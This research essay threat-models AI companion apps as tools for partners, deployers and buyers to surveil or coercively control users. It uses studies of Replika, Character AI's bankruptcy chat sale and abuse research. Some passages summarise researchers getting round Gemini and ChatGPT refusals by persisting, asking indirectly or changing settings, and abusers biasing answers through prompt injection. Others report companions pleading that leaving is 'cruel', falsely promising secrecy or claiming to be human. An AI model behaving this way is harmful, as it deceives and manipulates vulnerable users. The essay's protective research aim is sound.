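# Threat modeling AI companions for covert surveillance and coercive control

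## AI companions, coercive control and threat models

An AI companion is a conversational AI product with a lasting character, offered mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support. Replika and Character AI are the best-known examples. Over weeks and months, people tell these products about their partners, health and worries, and the software stores much of what they say. Anyone who can read that record or change how the character talks has some power over the person who confides in it. That could be a partner, a relative, the company that runs the companion or a stranger. Domestic abuse researchers have studied a closely related problem for years, because phones and shared accounts already let one partner watch another.

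The term "AI companion" has no sharp boundary. To choose which apps to survey, Brigham, Qin and Kohno (2026) used three criteria in *Examining Risks in the AI Companion Application Ecosystem*: the app presents a persistent social character with a recognisable identity, it allows free conversation instead of fixed choices, and an AI model generates the replies. ChatGPT and Claude don't meet the first criterion, although some people use them for company. An "astronomer" or "tattoo designer" with a name and a face meets all three, so the paper separates such task-focused characters from those designed for emotional, social or romantic conversation.

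### Inside a companion

An AI companion is built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces a reply. The model keeps nothing from one reply to the next, so the surrounding software gives it stored text each time the user writes. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) describe in detail Lita, a companion they built and ran for about a month in the workplace chat of nine colleagues in Japan. A persona text described a casual child of upper-primary-school age who answers in a sentence or two. The software stored the last 20 turns of conversation and up to 100 facts about each user. It also stored guesses about each user's habits, each with a confidence score, and up to 50 first-person notes on how Lita itself was supposedly changing. The software used the highest-scoring guesses and notes for each new reply.

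Lita's users could type one command to see what the system currently stored and inferred about them, and another to wipe it. The deployer, the company or person that runs a companion and decides its instructions, data handling and updates, could see much more. Ikeda and Ishikawa had the full history of what the software wrote to memory, and they collected the "internal thoughts" that Lita generated but never sent.

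Conversation with Lita was a poor guide to how the software was working. Two of its three memory layers never accumulated anything, because the software split text at spaces and Japanese is written without them, yet participants rated its recall above the midpoint of the scale. The sample was very small, at nine people, but the logs clearly show the fault, which the developers found only about four months after the trial.

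Commercial companions have the same parts under friendlier names. Replika invites users to write a "backstory" for their companion in plain sentences ("Catrina loves hiking"), which shapes its tone and behaviour. The backstory and stored memories make up the persona settings, which shape how the companion speaks to that user. The user can edit these settings, and presumably so can anyone else signed in to the account. On apps where people publish characters for others to talk to, a stranger wrote the original persona.

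Replika users can read, add and delete memories in a Memory tab. Replika also has what it calls a deeper system, hidden from users, that draws on patterns in the whole conversation history. The tab holds facts about the user and, according to Replika's *Profile Information*, about "the people in your life", so a partner who opens it may well find entries about himself and the friends the user confides in.

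*FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika using invented users with unusual personal details. Any detail that came back later must therefore have come from the account's memory and not from the model's general knowledge. On average, the visible memory showed about 20% less than the products had stored. Deleting everything cut the leakage substantially, but all five products still gave some details back. Four of the five are general assistants, so the 20% figure is not specific to companions.

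Then there are the chats themselves. Under Replika's *Privacy Policy*, the company keeps text messages for 24 months and photos, videos and voice messages for 12, while memories last as long as the account does. It syncs the history across every device the user signs in on. The only way to erase the whole message history is to delete the account, as Replika's *Can I delete my conversations* explains. The policy rules out using conversations for advertising, but it leaves a fair number of possible readers:

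- automated systems and, "where necessary", human reviewers looking for signs of serious harm or misuse
- outside AI suppliers that generate the replies, which receive conversation data after steps to remove identifying details
- authorities with a legal request
- a buyer of the business, including in a bankruptcy

Replika is more reassuring in its help pages than in its policy. It tells users there that only they can access their history and that people never read messages on its behalf. The most charitable reading is that no employee poses as the companion. Taken literally, these assurances conflict with human review, so a designer working out who can see what should rely on the policy.

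Many companions also message users unprompted. Every three minutes, Lita's software checked whether to send each user a message based on the recent conversation, a stored memory or a "thought" it had generated. A second call to the model blocked anything doubtful. Replika advertises check-ins "when it matters, not just when you open the app" and connections to the user's other apps. These messages can appear on a phone while someone else is holding it. Whoever controls the persona settings can also influence what the companion sends.

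Only the deployer can update the companion. It can swap the model or rewrite the instructions for every user at once, and users may notice only a change in the companion's manner. Running the companion on the user's own device would weaken that control. *Embedded AI Companion System on Edge Devices* (2026) describes a prototype of this kind, which works out memories and a personality profile while the user is idle. However, this keeps the whole record on a device that a partner can pick up.

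### Coercive control

Sociologist and forensic social worker Evan Stark set out the idea of coercive control in his 2007 book *Coercive Control*. He objected to measuring abuse by injuries, arguing that many women lived under something closer to a regime, with food logs and rules about dress, speech and work. A later review article, Stark and Hester (2019), repeats his definitions of coercion as "the use of force or threats to compel or dispel a particular ..." and control as "structural forms of deprivation, exploitation, and command that compel obedience indirectly". When the two occur together, they produce what Stark calls a "condition of unfreedom".

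An abuser can exert control "indirectly", without being present. In one English prosecution that Stark and Hester cite, a woman had stopped wearing makeup, doing her hair and using health services to avoid making her partner jealous. That man was also violent, but Stark and Hester estimate that perhaps a third of cases involve no notable violence. They point to a study of 965 separating couples in Arizona. Of the women who reported forced sex, escalating violence or threats to their lives after separation, 80% had described a marriage with moderate to high coercive control and little or no physical violence. England and Wales, and later Scotland, have written coercive control into criminal law.

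Stark tied his account closely to men's power over women, and how far it applies beyond that is disputed. Hester has found the pattern in same-sex couples too. eSafety's *Coercive control*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, extends it to an elderly person abused by a relative who is their carer.

In their review, Stark and Hester observe that an abuser tailors the abuse to his partner, using his privileged access to personal information about her. If she uses an AI companion, its memory holds this kind of information in one place, and may include things she has never told him.

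Technology-facilitated abuse is the use of devices, accounts or software to monitor, harass or control someone. eSafety gives the example of an abuser who changes the settings on smart devices so that the heating or lights come on at unexpected times, making the other person doubt their own mind. AI can also play a part in abuse without spying on anyone. *Same violence, different answer* (2026) opens with an imagined woman whose partner wants to see her location at all times. She has given up arguing and asks an AI assistant to draft the apology he expects from her for refusing.

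Stalkerware is software that lets one person secretly monitor another's device, for instance by recording what they type. It takes little skill to obtain. *The technification of domestic abuse* (Sugiura, Button and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research that found spyware in the official app stores. It also cites a 2014 survey by the charity Women's Aid in which nearly a third of abused people reported spyware or location trackers on their phones or computers.

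A dual-use app, by contrast, has a legitimate purpose but can also be used to monitor someone against their will. One couple might share locations to make meeting up easier, while in another relationship a man uses the same app, with the same settings, to follow his partner's movements. An analyst can't tell these uses apart by inspecting the code, because the difference lies in the relationship. Sugiura and colleagues also report that abusers have moved from special equipment to monitoring people through the victims' own accounts. An AI companion with a synced history fits this pattern quite well, although nobody designed it for spying.

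### Threat models

A threat model is a structured account of what needs protecting, who might attack it, what they are able to do, and which defences to use. These parts depend on one another. For example, Replika encrypts messages on their way to its servers, which protects them from an eavesdropper on the network but not from a partner who knows the password.

Securing a companion means protecting the secrecy of its chats, memories and inferences, as well as the user's ability to trust that nobody else is speaking through the character. Covert steering means using a companion to influence a user's beliefs, disclosures or actions without the user knowing that someone intends it. An adversary who can only read the chats cannot steer the user directly, but learns a lot about what would work.

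The first adversary to consider is someone close to the user. Security researchers call a privacy threat from a partner, relative, friend or carer an "intimate threat". Such a person often has the phone within reach and, as Sugiura and colleagues put it, may know, guess or extort the passcode. *Supporting Socially Constrained Private Communications with SecureWhispers* (2025) also assumes the abuser has access to shared devices and accounts. Replika makes users responsible for keeping others off their accounts and devices, which someone under coercive control may be unable to do.

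*The deployer* needs no password because it already holds the records. It also writes the companion's instructions and decides how much of the memory users can see. An adversary in a threat model need not be malicious. Jarin and colleagues treat the platform as an adversary even though its main aim in their model is to personalise replies.

*An outsider* has neither the closeness nor the authority. Outsiders include intruders, data buyers and anyone who plants text for a companion to read. In a test of Gemini with access to email, Jarin and colleagues got stored personal details to leak to outside recipients at a rate of 31.9%. A companion with similar access could leak details in the same way, though they did not test one. Outsiders and people close to the user are both third parties, meaning anyone other than the user and the deployer who can read or influence the companion.

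The categories of adversary can overlap. Lita's users worked at the same firm as the people running it, and anyone can download its model, so one person could be both the deployer and someone close to the user. The choice of adversaries also determines what a study can find. Brigham and colleagues looked at harms that apps do to their users and harms that malicious users do to other people, which leaves out a partner reading the user's chats.

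The evidence for defences comes in three grades. Outcome evidence, the hardest to get, shows that a measure made abused people safer. Common sense is a weak substitute for it, because even an obvious remedy such as leaving an abuser may not end the abuse. In research that Stark and Hester quote, over 90% of the women experienced abuse after separation. A measured technical effect shows only that a feature worked as intended, as when Jarin and colleagues found that deletion reduced leakage. It does not show that an emptied memory protects anyone at home, where a suspicious partner might demand to know why it is empty. The third grade is the judgement of practitioners who work with abuse. eSafety, for example, suggests calling for help from a friend's phone and involving a support worker, because an abuser who finds out may become worse. Such advice may be sound, and for many situations it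 is all there is, but it does not show how much safer people become.

People who worry about AI companions disagree about where the main danger comes from. Some think it comes from someone close to the user, who has the phone, the password and a motive. Others think it comes from the deployer, which can read and adjust every companion it runs without breaking into anything. A third group argues that some monitoring protects users, particularly children and people in crisis, so shutting out every observer would also do harm. A fourth argues that coercive control is the wrong comparison, because it describes domination within a personal relationship and fits badly when the other party is a company or a piece of software.

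## The view that the main danger is someone close to the user

On this view, the most dangerous reader of a companion chat is the one who can act on it. Suppose a woman tells her AI companion that she is saving money to leave her husband. An employee at the company that runs it might see the message, but he doesn't know her and has little reason to care. If her husband read it, he could empty her bank account, hide her passport or hurt her. He also has a strong motive to find out what she is thinking, which few hackers have.

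The other half of the case is that such people are common. Roughly a quarter of women who have had a partner have suffered violence from one, according to World Health Organization figures cited in *Same violence, different answer*. Snooping seems to be even more common. *Privacy threats in intimate relationships* (Levy and Schneier, 2020) cites a survey in which 31% of participants admitted to looking through another person's phone without permission in the past year. It also cites an NPR survey of US domestic violence shelters, in which 85% had worked with survivors whose stalkers used GPS devices and 75% had helped people whose abusers eavesdropped with remote tools. A shelter could be counted after a single case, so these figures don't measure what share of clients had the problem.

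Even so, security researchers have mostly planned for other attackers. Levy and Schneier cite a review of 40 academic analyses of smart home security. The analyses covered 29 kinds of attacker and 100 kinds of threat but hardly mentioned domestic abusers.

### Four assumptions that fail at home

Levy and Schneier looked at threats from partners, parents, adult children of elderly people, paid carers and friends, and found four features these threats tend to share, each of which contradicts an assumption behind ordinary security. They use the word "attacker" without moral judgement, so it covers a worried daughter as well as a violent husband.

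Ordinary security assumes that attackers give up when the effort exceeds the reward. A burglar won't try 10,000 combinations on a padlock, but Schneier did as a child, on a lock in his own house, because he had the time. People close to the victim act out of love, worry, jealousy or a wish for control, often in combination. In one of the paper's examples, a man wants to see when his wife is on her way home, both to start dinner and to check that she isn't near a certain person's house. Bellini, who studies abusive partners, observes that designers of tools against phishing and fraud have mainly had financially motivated attackers in mind. A jealous partner might closely read eight months of chat about someone's day at work, which a thief would have no reason to do.

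Passwords, login codes and fingerprint readers also work best when the attacker is somewhere else. In a shared home, the attacker may be able to read a login code from the locked screen of the victim's phone. Levy and Schneier mention a woman who used her sleeping husband's hand to unlock his phone. Some survivors reported that they had secured their own phones but the abuser still monitored them through a child's. Living together also gives an attacker other ways to hurt the victim, which is why advocates sometimes advise against cutting off the attacker's digital access.

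Many privacy protections rely on consent, which assumes that the person who agrees to the terms is the person whose data is at stake, and that she is free to refuse. In families, neither may be true. Whoever pays for a family phone plan may be able to see data for everyone on it. A son with power of attorney can agree to monitoring on behalf of a mother with dementia, even if he will be the one watching. In one study that Levy and Schneier describe, adult children liked sensors, cameras and location tracking more than their elderly mothers did, and typically thought they could persuade their mothers to accept them. The same could happen with an AI companion for a lonely parent. When persuasion fails, an attacker can use threats, and a website very probably cannot tell that someone is logging in because her partner is standing over her.

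The last assumption is that only the owner of an account knows certain facts. A husband knows the name of his wife's first pet and her mother's maiden name. Facebook has used a backup check that asks people to identify friends in photographs, which a partner can usually do too. He may also know about her immigration status or an illness she has kept from her family, which gives him leverage over her. An AI companion's memory is another source of such facts.

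### What abusers do with phones and accounts

Freed, Palmer and colleagues (2018), in *A Stalker's Paradise*, provide much of the evidence behind this view. They ran 11 focus groups with 39 survivors and interviewed 50 professionals, including case managers, social workers, lawyers and police officers. The work took place at New York City's Family Justice Centers, where abused people can get legal, housing and other help. From about 1,000 pages of transcripts, the researchers identified 27 types of attack and sorted them into four classes:

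- Some abusers exploit their ownership of a device or account. Twenty participants described abusers who had bought and paid for the victim's devices, and 27 described abusers who controlled the victim's accounts, often through a shared phone plan.
- Others get into a device or account that belongs to the victim. Twenty-eight participants described people who had shared passwords while the relationship was still good. Another 26 spoke of "hacking", which usually meant guessing a password or the answer to a security question.
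- Abusers without any access can still send threats or post about the victim. Forty-nine participants brought up harassment on social media.
- Abusers also expose private information, or threaten to. Twenty-eight participants reported this, with examples that included intimate images and a person's HIV status.

Many of these attacks need little skill. Freed and colleagues call the typical attacker a "UI-bound adversary", where UI stands for user interface, because he logs in and uses the same buttons and menus as the victim. Software that looks for intruders has difficulty detecting him because the right person appears to be using the account. Participants knew of three confirmed cases of spyware, and 15 suspected it because the abuser knew too much. None of them had checked with antivirus software or similar tools, so these numbers are a poor measure of how common spyware was.

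Nine survivors said that an abuser had used his access to find and delete evidence they had collected against him. One had kept a journal on her phone of what was happening. He told her that the device needed an update, forced the password out of her and erased it.

The study is better at showing what abusers do than how often they do it. It counts participants who raised a subject, and the professionals among them drew on their work with hundreds of clients in total. All the survivors were women who had reached support services, and all but one no longer lived with the abuser. The study includes almost no one still living under control, though these people may be the most likely to confide in an AI companion because they have few others to talk to. Levy also co-wrote Freed's paper, so the agreement between the two papers is not independent confirmation.

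Seven years later, the threat model in *Towards On-Device Evidence Gathering for Intimate Partner Infiltration* (2025) still assumes that the attacker has limited technical ability and is restricted to actions such as viewing content and changing settings. This assumption is carried over from earlier work, so it isn't a new finding. Chayn, a survivor organisation, says in its guide *Someone accessed my accounts without my permission* that attackers most often get in through emotional manipulation, such as pressure to share a password, and less often through hacking or spyware. This is practitioners' judgement, and it fits what Freed and colleagues heard. Chayn also warns that AI tools now help people with little technical skill to guess logins or impersonate someone. An ordinary partner can therefore probably do more than in 2018, though he has little need for these tools if he already knows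 the password.

### Partners who read AI chats

Some people read their partners' conversations with AI. *The New Relationship Minefield* (Haupt, 2026), published in TIME magazine, reports that people are discovering painful secrets this way. In a letter in HealthyWomen's *How Is AI Affecting Sex and Relationships*, one woman writes that she picked up her partner's phone while hers was charging, to ask an AI about something her son was studying. She found an intimate conversation between her partner and a chatbot open on the screen. She knew it was wrong, she writes, but "it was right there", and she scrolled back through pages of it, some of them sexual.

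In Audioboom's podcast interview *Her Boyfriend Talked to ChatGPT About Their Relationship and They Broke Up*, the writer Lindsey Hall describes leaving her boyfriend after she found ChatGPT conversations in which he had listed his doubts about her. A Russian news item, Lenta.ru's *Мужчина прочитал переписку жены с ChatGPT и узнал неприятную правду* (2026), retells an anonymous Reddit post by a husband who read his wife's chats and learned that she stayed with him only because she couldn't afford a divorce.

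These stories show how easily someone can read another person's chats. The woman in the letter needed only a phone within reach and a few spare minutes. The stories are weaker evidence about abuse, because none describes a controlling partner, two of the three people who read the chats were women reading men's, and the Reddit post could be invented. Hall and the husband on Reddit read ChatGPT histories, while the man in the letter was certainly using his chatbot as a companion, whatever the product was.

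Many people will sympathise with Hall, who says she doesn't regret reading the conversations. Levy and Schneier discuss similar cases, including a governor of Alabama whose messages to his lover synced to his wife's iPad. They argue that privacy design should not depend on what the snooper finds. The Reddit story shows why. If that husband had been controlling, he would have learned that his wife stayed because she had no money, and that he could keep her there by making sure she never had any.

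People in abusive relationships also leave more for someone reading their chats to find. According to *Same violence, different answer*, they describe their situations to chatbots and may do so before telling anyone else. *AI Safety Interfaces for Domestic Violence Support*, a white paper on chatbot design, says survivors often start indirectly, by asking whether a partner's behaviour is normal or whether they should hide something from him. The AI may not warn them that these conversations are risky. In an expert review cited in *Same violence, different answer*, four models, two of them designed specifically for intimate partner violence, answered questions about technology-facilitated abuse, and 60% of the responses lacked critical safety warnings.

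A partner who can't get into the chats can demand to see them, which takes no technical skill or security flaw. In Freed and colleagues' study, threats such as "give me your password or get out of my house" were a common way for abusers to obtain access. Even if he never looks, a woman who expects an inspection will write with him in mind. She might keep using her companion but stop speaking freely to it, even if she spoke freely nowhere else. Chayn lists constantly watching what one writes or saves among the ways people feel after someone has accessed their accounts.

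A less conspicuous way to gain access is to own the device or account. Hello Barbie, a talking doll, recorded children's conversations and, according to Levy and Schneier, emailed the audio to their parents without the children knowing. Whether parents should have such access is a separate question, but the doll shows that a product can treat the buyer, rather than the person talking to it, as the customer. The law may offer less help in these cases. Weinberger Law Group's *Careful! What You Tell ChatGPT During Divorce Could Be Used Against You*, advice from a US law firm, tells readers that a spouse has no right to log into their password-protected accounts, but it is harder to call a spouse an intruder when the account is in that spouse's name.

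### Changing what the companion tells her

A partner who has signed in can also edit the persona settings. There seem to be no published cases of a partner doing this. The nearest evidence is an experiment that Haesoo Kim, Thomas Ristenpart and Nicola Dell presented at CHI 2026, a human-computer interaction conference. Ristenpart and Dell also worked on the 2018 study with Freed.

*Anticipating and Responding to Emerging Forms of Technology-facilitated Gender-Based Violence* (Kim, 2026) summarises four speculative scenarios of coercive control with AI. They range from AI-written harassment and verbal abuse, through material for gaslighting (making someone doubt her own memory or judgement), to biased answers. To bias the answers, the abuser uses prompt injection, which means placing text where an AI will read it in order to change its replies. He needs only his own chatbot to write harassment.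 Biased answers are more insidious because the victim keeps consulting an AI that she believes is neutral. For example, she might ask whether it is normal for a partner to check her phone and get a reply that he has influenced.

The researchers then tested commercial products, which the white paper identifies as Gemini and ChatGPT. Both refused blunt requests for harmful content. The researchers got round the refusals by persisting or asking indirectly, and in some cases by changing the AI's settings. Kim adds that the products' responses sometimes included hints about how to overcome their guardrails, and that harm could build up over repeated exchanges.

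The experiment measured a technical effect: what two general assistants would do for a determined user. It leaves open how often abusers try this and how a victim would respond to the answers. Companions might be easier to bias, since they invite the user to shape a personality, which they then maintain. They might also be harder to bias in the abuser's favor, because the victim's long history of complaints about him would compete with whatever he had added. Nobody appears to have tested either possibility with a partner as the attacker.

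### A partner who pays

In a hypothetical case, Paul bought his partner Marta's phone and set it up for her. He opened her companion account with his own email address and pays for the subscription. Like Replika, the app lets anyone who is signed in edit the companion's backstory and memories, and it syncs the chat history across devices.

Paying for the subscription lets Paul cancel it and see on his card statement that Marta has a companion and when the subscription renews. Everything else he can see or do comes from holding the account and having the phone in his home. If Marta had opened the account herself, with an email address and passcodes that Paul didn't know, he could have paid for years without seeing any of her conversations, unless he made her show him.

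As it is, he can see her chats from his own device. If the company keeps data for as long as Replika does, he can see two years of messages and one year of photos and voice messages. The memory page summarizes her health, her worries and the people in her life, including him. The times of her messages show him when she was awake and needed someone to talk to.

He can also lock Marta out with a new password, or delete the account along with any record she has kept there of what he does to her. He can rewrite the backstory so that the companion tends to take his side, and add memories of things that never happened. The software treats anything he types into the chat as hers, so it may store it as a fact about her. He can't replace the underlying model or alter the company's instructions. He also can't be sure what the companion will do with his additions, and it may well keep telling her that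 his behaviour isn't normal.

Paul's inferences may be more useful to him than any single message. Marta's questions about rents in another town suggest that she means to leave, even if she never writes it down. If a friend's name comes up every week, he knows whom to drive away. He can also question the companion while signed in as her. Deleting the companion's memories wouldn't fully protect her, since Jarin and colleagues found that some details can survive deletion.

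Paul could have an AI do the analysis for him. In *When AI Becomes the Abuser's Echo Chamber*, a survivor who writes as jessmaeve describes a partner of 23 years who gave ChatGPT transcripts of her phone calls and asked it to interpret her tone. He had required her to give friends and family a number on which every call was recorded. He also built a custom model to comb through her journals, poems and essays. He treated the results as the truth about her and used them to prepare his interrogations. This is one person's account, and the AI was his tool, not her companion. But Paul could get Marta's words from one place, while this man had to collect his partner's from several.

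Marta may notice very little of this. Chayn's warning signs include strange login alerts, changed settings, and someone bringing up conversations you haven't shared with them. Because Paul's email address is on the account, the alerts may go to him. If the companion becomes colder or readier to make excuses for Paul, he may have edited it, but a company update can also change its manner. The trial of Lita showed that users are also poor judges of what the software is doing. The clearest sign would probably be Paul mentioning something she had told only the companion.

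Most of what Paul could do has a precedent in other technology, and only some of it has one in AI chats:

| What Paul does | Public accounts involving AI chats | Evidence from other technology |
|---|---|---|
| Reads chats on Marta's unlocked phone | Partners have read AI chats, once with a chatbot used as a companion; no account describes an abuser | At least 16 of Freed and colleagues' participants described abusers going through devices |
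| Demands to be shown the chats | None found | Abusers forced victims to reveal passwords |
| Reads through an account he owns | None found | Abusers used phone plans and online backups; Hello Barbie sent recordings to parents |
| Locks her out or deletes the record | None found | Abusers changed passwords, smashed phones and erased evidence |
| Edits persona settings or memories | None found; Kim and colleagues explored biased answers in an experiment with general assistants | Abusers impersonated victims from their own accounts |
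| Has his own AI analyse her words | jessmaeve describes this with calls and journals, not companion chats | Not applicable |

The lack of known cases in which someone edited a partner's companion is hard to interpret. The people who read a partner's chats came forward themselves, usually because what they found had hurt them. A man who has rewritten his partner's companion has no such reason to come forward, and she may never find out. Editing may also be rare because reading chats and making threats take less thought and already work.

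## The view that the main danger is whoever runs the companion

Paul, the partner who opened Marta's account for her, could read her chats and edit her companion's backstory. The company that runs the app can read any user's chats and rewrite any companion without needing a user's password.

Much of what Paul could do also depended on the company's choices to sync the history to every device and to let anyone who was signed in rewrite the memories. Someone who worries mainly about partners therefore still has a reason to examine deployers closely.

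Marta has some defences against Paul, such as opening a new account on a friend's phone, though using them may be dangerous. She can do very little against the company except stop using the companion, because its software has to process what she writes in order to reply.

The company can also change the character overnight. In February 2023 Luka, which runs Replika, stopped its companions from engaging in erotic role-play, and many users felt they had lost a partner. A month later it restored the feature for users who had joined before the change. The episode shows how quickly a company can alter a relationship that its users thought of as their own, though it is a poor example of covert steering because Luka wasn't trying to influence what anyone believed.

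The company also has a financial interest in attachment, since someone who feels close to a companion will probably keep paying for it. Character AI's customers typically spend two hours a day on its platform, according to a court filing reported in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026).

A company can harm its users without singling anyone out. If lonely people stay subscribed for longer, it has little incentive to help them become less lonely. One objection is that the company wants Marta's subscription but doesn't care about her, and has no wish to punish her for planning to leave home. That is probably right for most users. But the chats it collects can end up with people who do take an interest in Marta, whether or not "coercive control" is the right name for the company's power.

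### Thirty companion apps

Brigham and colleagues conducted the broadest survey of what these companies do. In October 2025 they searched Apple's App Store and Google's Play Store for "AI Companion", "AI Girlfriend" and "AI Boyfriend", and found 881 listings. After sorting these and removing duplicates, they had 489 apps that offered companions at least partly for emotional, social or romantic conversation.

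They examined 30 of these closely: the ten with the most reviews, ten chosen at random from the rest of the most-reviewed tenth, and ten from the remaining 90%. In December 2025 one researcher used the walkthrough method, going through each app as a new user would and recording the screen from sign-up to the attempt to delete the account. The chats followed a script of nine messages, including "im depressed", based on real conversations with chatbots. In January 2026 a researcher also read the apps' policies.

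Of the 27 apps whose privacy policies were found, 19 stated that they collect users' conversations with companions. Some of the others may do so under broader wording. Nine apps' policies explicitly allowed the company to train AI models on what users write or upload, and 14 used vague phrases such as "improving our services". Jupi AI promised not to train on this material but warned that its outside suppliers might. Only Grok let users opt out of training and keep using the service.

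Eleven apps had policies that warned users against putting personal information in their chats. Tolan describes its companions as "friends", but its terms include the line "you must not submit Input that (i) contains personal data", a rule that seems hard to follow when confiding in a friend.

Many apps gather intimate details before the first message. Seven asked about sexual and romantic interests, and BALA AI's options included "secret affair" and "domination". Linky AI gave users in-app currency for supplying photos, height, weight and occupation. Of the apps that asked about sexual orientation or interests, only one declared on its App Store page that it collected sensitive information. Companies fill in these declarations themselves, so the declarations probably understate what the apps collect and are unreliable for comparing them. Character AI declared 18 types of data on the App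 Store, more than any other app, but it may have reported its data collection more thoroughly than its rivals did.

On the Play Store, three apps declared that they do not encrypt data, and five gave users no stated way to request deletion.

The researchers also recorded features that encourage people to stay. Twelve apps had levels to climb, including "intimacy" levels that rose as the user interacted with the companion. Anna AI Sweetheart gave users one "gem" for every five minutes in the app. When a user tried to leave a chat, two apps showed a plea, written as if by the companion, suggesting that leaving would be "cruel". EVA AI Girlfriend presented advertisements for its premium subscription as if they came from the companion.

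Replika showed users deleting their accounts a picture of the companion with its arms crossed and the words "Is this the end?". Replika erases the full message history only when the user deletes the account, so someone who wants to remove everything she wrote about her partner has to get past this screen.

Brigham and colleagues call such features potential "dark patterns", meaning designs that push users towards choices that mainly benefit the company. They don't claim to know how strongly these designs influence users. A walkthrough can show that a company wrote the plea, but finding out whether it makes people stay requires an experiment.

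As for AI labels, 14 of the 30 apps displayed a notice about AI during the walkthrough. All 14 notices stated that AI had generated the content, and eight added that it was fictional. Nine apps put the notice at the top of the chat, where it disappeared from view as messages accumulated. Only two kept it visible throughout. The researchers could open the terms of service for 18 apps:

| Where the AI notice appeared | Apps |
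|---|---|
| In the app and in its policies | 8 |
| In the policies only | 5 |
| In the app only | 3 |
| In neither | 2 |

So seven of these 18 apps displayed no notice where a user was likely to see it. A companion's own replies can also contradict the label. In November 2026 the law scholar Andelka Phillips, in *The Ticker Tape*, asked companions on several services whether they were human. A character on Nastia replied that it was "fully flesh and blood", while Pi answered that it was an AI. These were only a handful of exchanges, and some of the characters were playing a part. A user who chooses to talk to Oscar Wilde presumably knows the character is an AI. Even an accurate label would not answer Marta's more pressing question of who else can read the replies.

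Brigham and colleagues looked only at what a user can see and did not inspect servers or test the security of the models, so their findings about data show only what companies declare. A company might store more than it admits, or reserve the right to train on chats and never do so. The researchers bought no subscriptions and left out websites, and they warn against treating their counts as representative of all companion apps.

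The study's threat model also leaves out anyone who monitors the companion's own user. The malicious users it includes harm people outside the app, for instance by turning someone's photo into sexual images. The study is good evidence that deployers collect a great deal of data, but it can't show that they are more dangerous than users' partners, because it doesn't cover partners.

### The sale of Character AI

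Marta can choose which company to trust when she signs up, but she has no say in who owns it later. Character AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). It then began selling its assets, which included private chats from more than 21 million US accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the buyer would also get IP addresses, location-related data and the internal risk scores the company had given to users it flagged.

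Users had some reason to think this couldn't happen. Constantin (2026) reports in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* that the company stated in its privacy policy, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." But the policy also allowed the company to transfer personal data if the company was sold. The US Trustee's office, the part of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcies, called the policy "ambiguous" and added that the company had changed the wording on 1 July, while it was looking for a buyer.

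The characters were more reassuring about privacy than the policy was. The Trustee's filing quotes a chatbot's answer to a user who asked whether it would share their conversations: "Not without your explicit permission". *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) describes a test by two consumer groups in which a character posing as a therapist promised that "anything you share here stays just between you and me". A character can't control what the company does with its records. The model produced a reply that suited a therapist, and a user could easily have taken it as a promise from the company.

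On 14 November Character AI chose a lead bidder, which offered $10 million in cash for the app and the chats. The bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, was one day old. Character AI asked the court to let it keep the bidder's backer confidential, but the judge accepted the bidder only on condition that the company name the backer. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

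*Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the signed contract called for a court order allowing the chats to move "without requiring any further consent of any third parties". Character AI's assurances to the buyer about privacy and consent would expire when the sale closed, and the buyer did not commit to any privacy or safety rules after that.

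Forty-two attorneys general objected, arguing that state law barred the sale of users' personal information, particularly chats that were sensitive or that users had written as minors. According to Constantin, they also complained that the contract let the buyer ignore the old privacy policy and refuse users' requests to delete their data. But Sydney Saubestre, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Smalley that a buyer would be bound by the old policy, though it could change its practices if users consented, perhaps in return for incentives. Nguyen (2026) reported in *Keeping Kids Safe* that, at the states' urging, the court ordered the appointment of an independent privacy ombudsman to review any sale.

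Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December. Its bid was worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney separately won a $20 million licence to some of the technology, but not to the app or the chat histories. As of 5 December 2026, the sale still needed the judge's approval, and a hearing was due on 7 and 8 December.

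In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.ai denies that it is selling chats to a data buyer. It says user information is moving with the platform so that people can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. It also promises that no under-18s' accounts or data will go to the platform's buyer.

Continuity, as the company argues, is a reason to transfer the chats of users who want to stay. Many would be upset to lose a companion they had talked to for a year, and a companion without its history would hardly be the same one. But that doesn't apply to someone who stopped using the app long ago and never heard about the bankruptcy. Saubestre's proposal to make customers opt in before their data moves would respect both groups.

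The promise about under-18s improves on the earlier terms, but it can only work for users whom Character AI knows to be under 18. A 15-year-old who gave a false date of birth would probably be transferred with the adults. Jones also points out that Character AI trains its models on users' conversations and that the models are part of the sale, so deleting a child's chats would not prove that the models had kept nothing from them. The US Federal Trade Commission has ordered companies outside the companion industry to destroy models as well as the data used to train them.

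The attorneys general worry that little in the contract would stop the buyer, or anyone it sold the chats to, from misusing them, though nobody has shown that the buyer intends to.

### Chats that a court can reach

A court can override a company's promise to delete. In 2025, *The New York Times* and other publishers suing OpenAI over copyright wanted ChatGPT's output logs as evidence. *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig. 5.13.25 Order ECF No. 551* (2025) recounts that the judge refused a request for "wholesale preservation" in January and asked whether OpenAI could separate out or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. In May she ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had erased and those in "Temporary Chat", a mode designed to leave no history.

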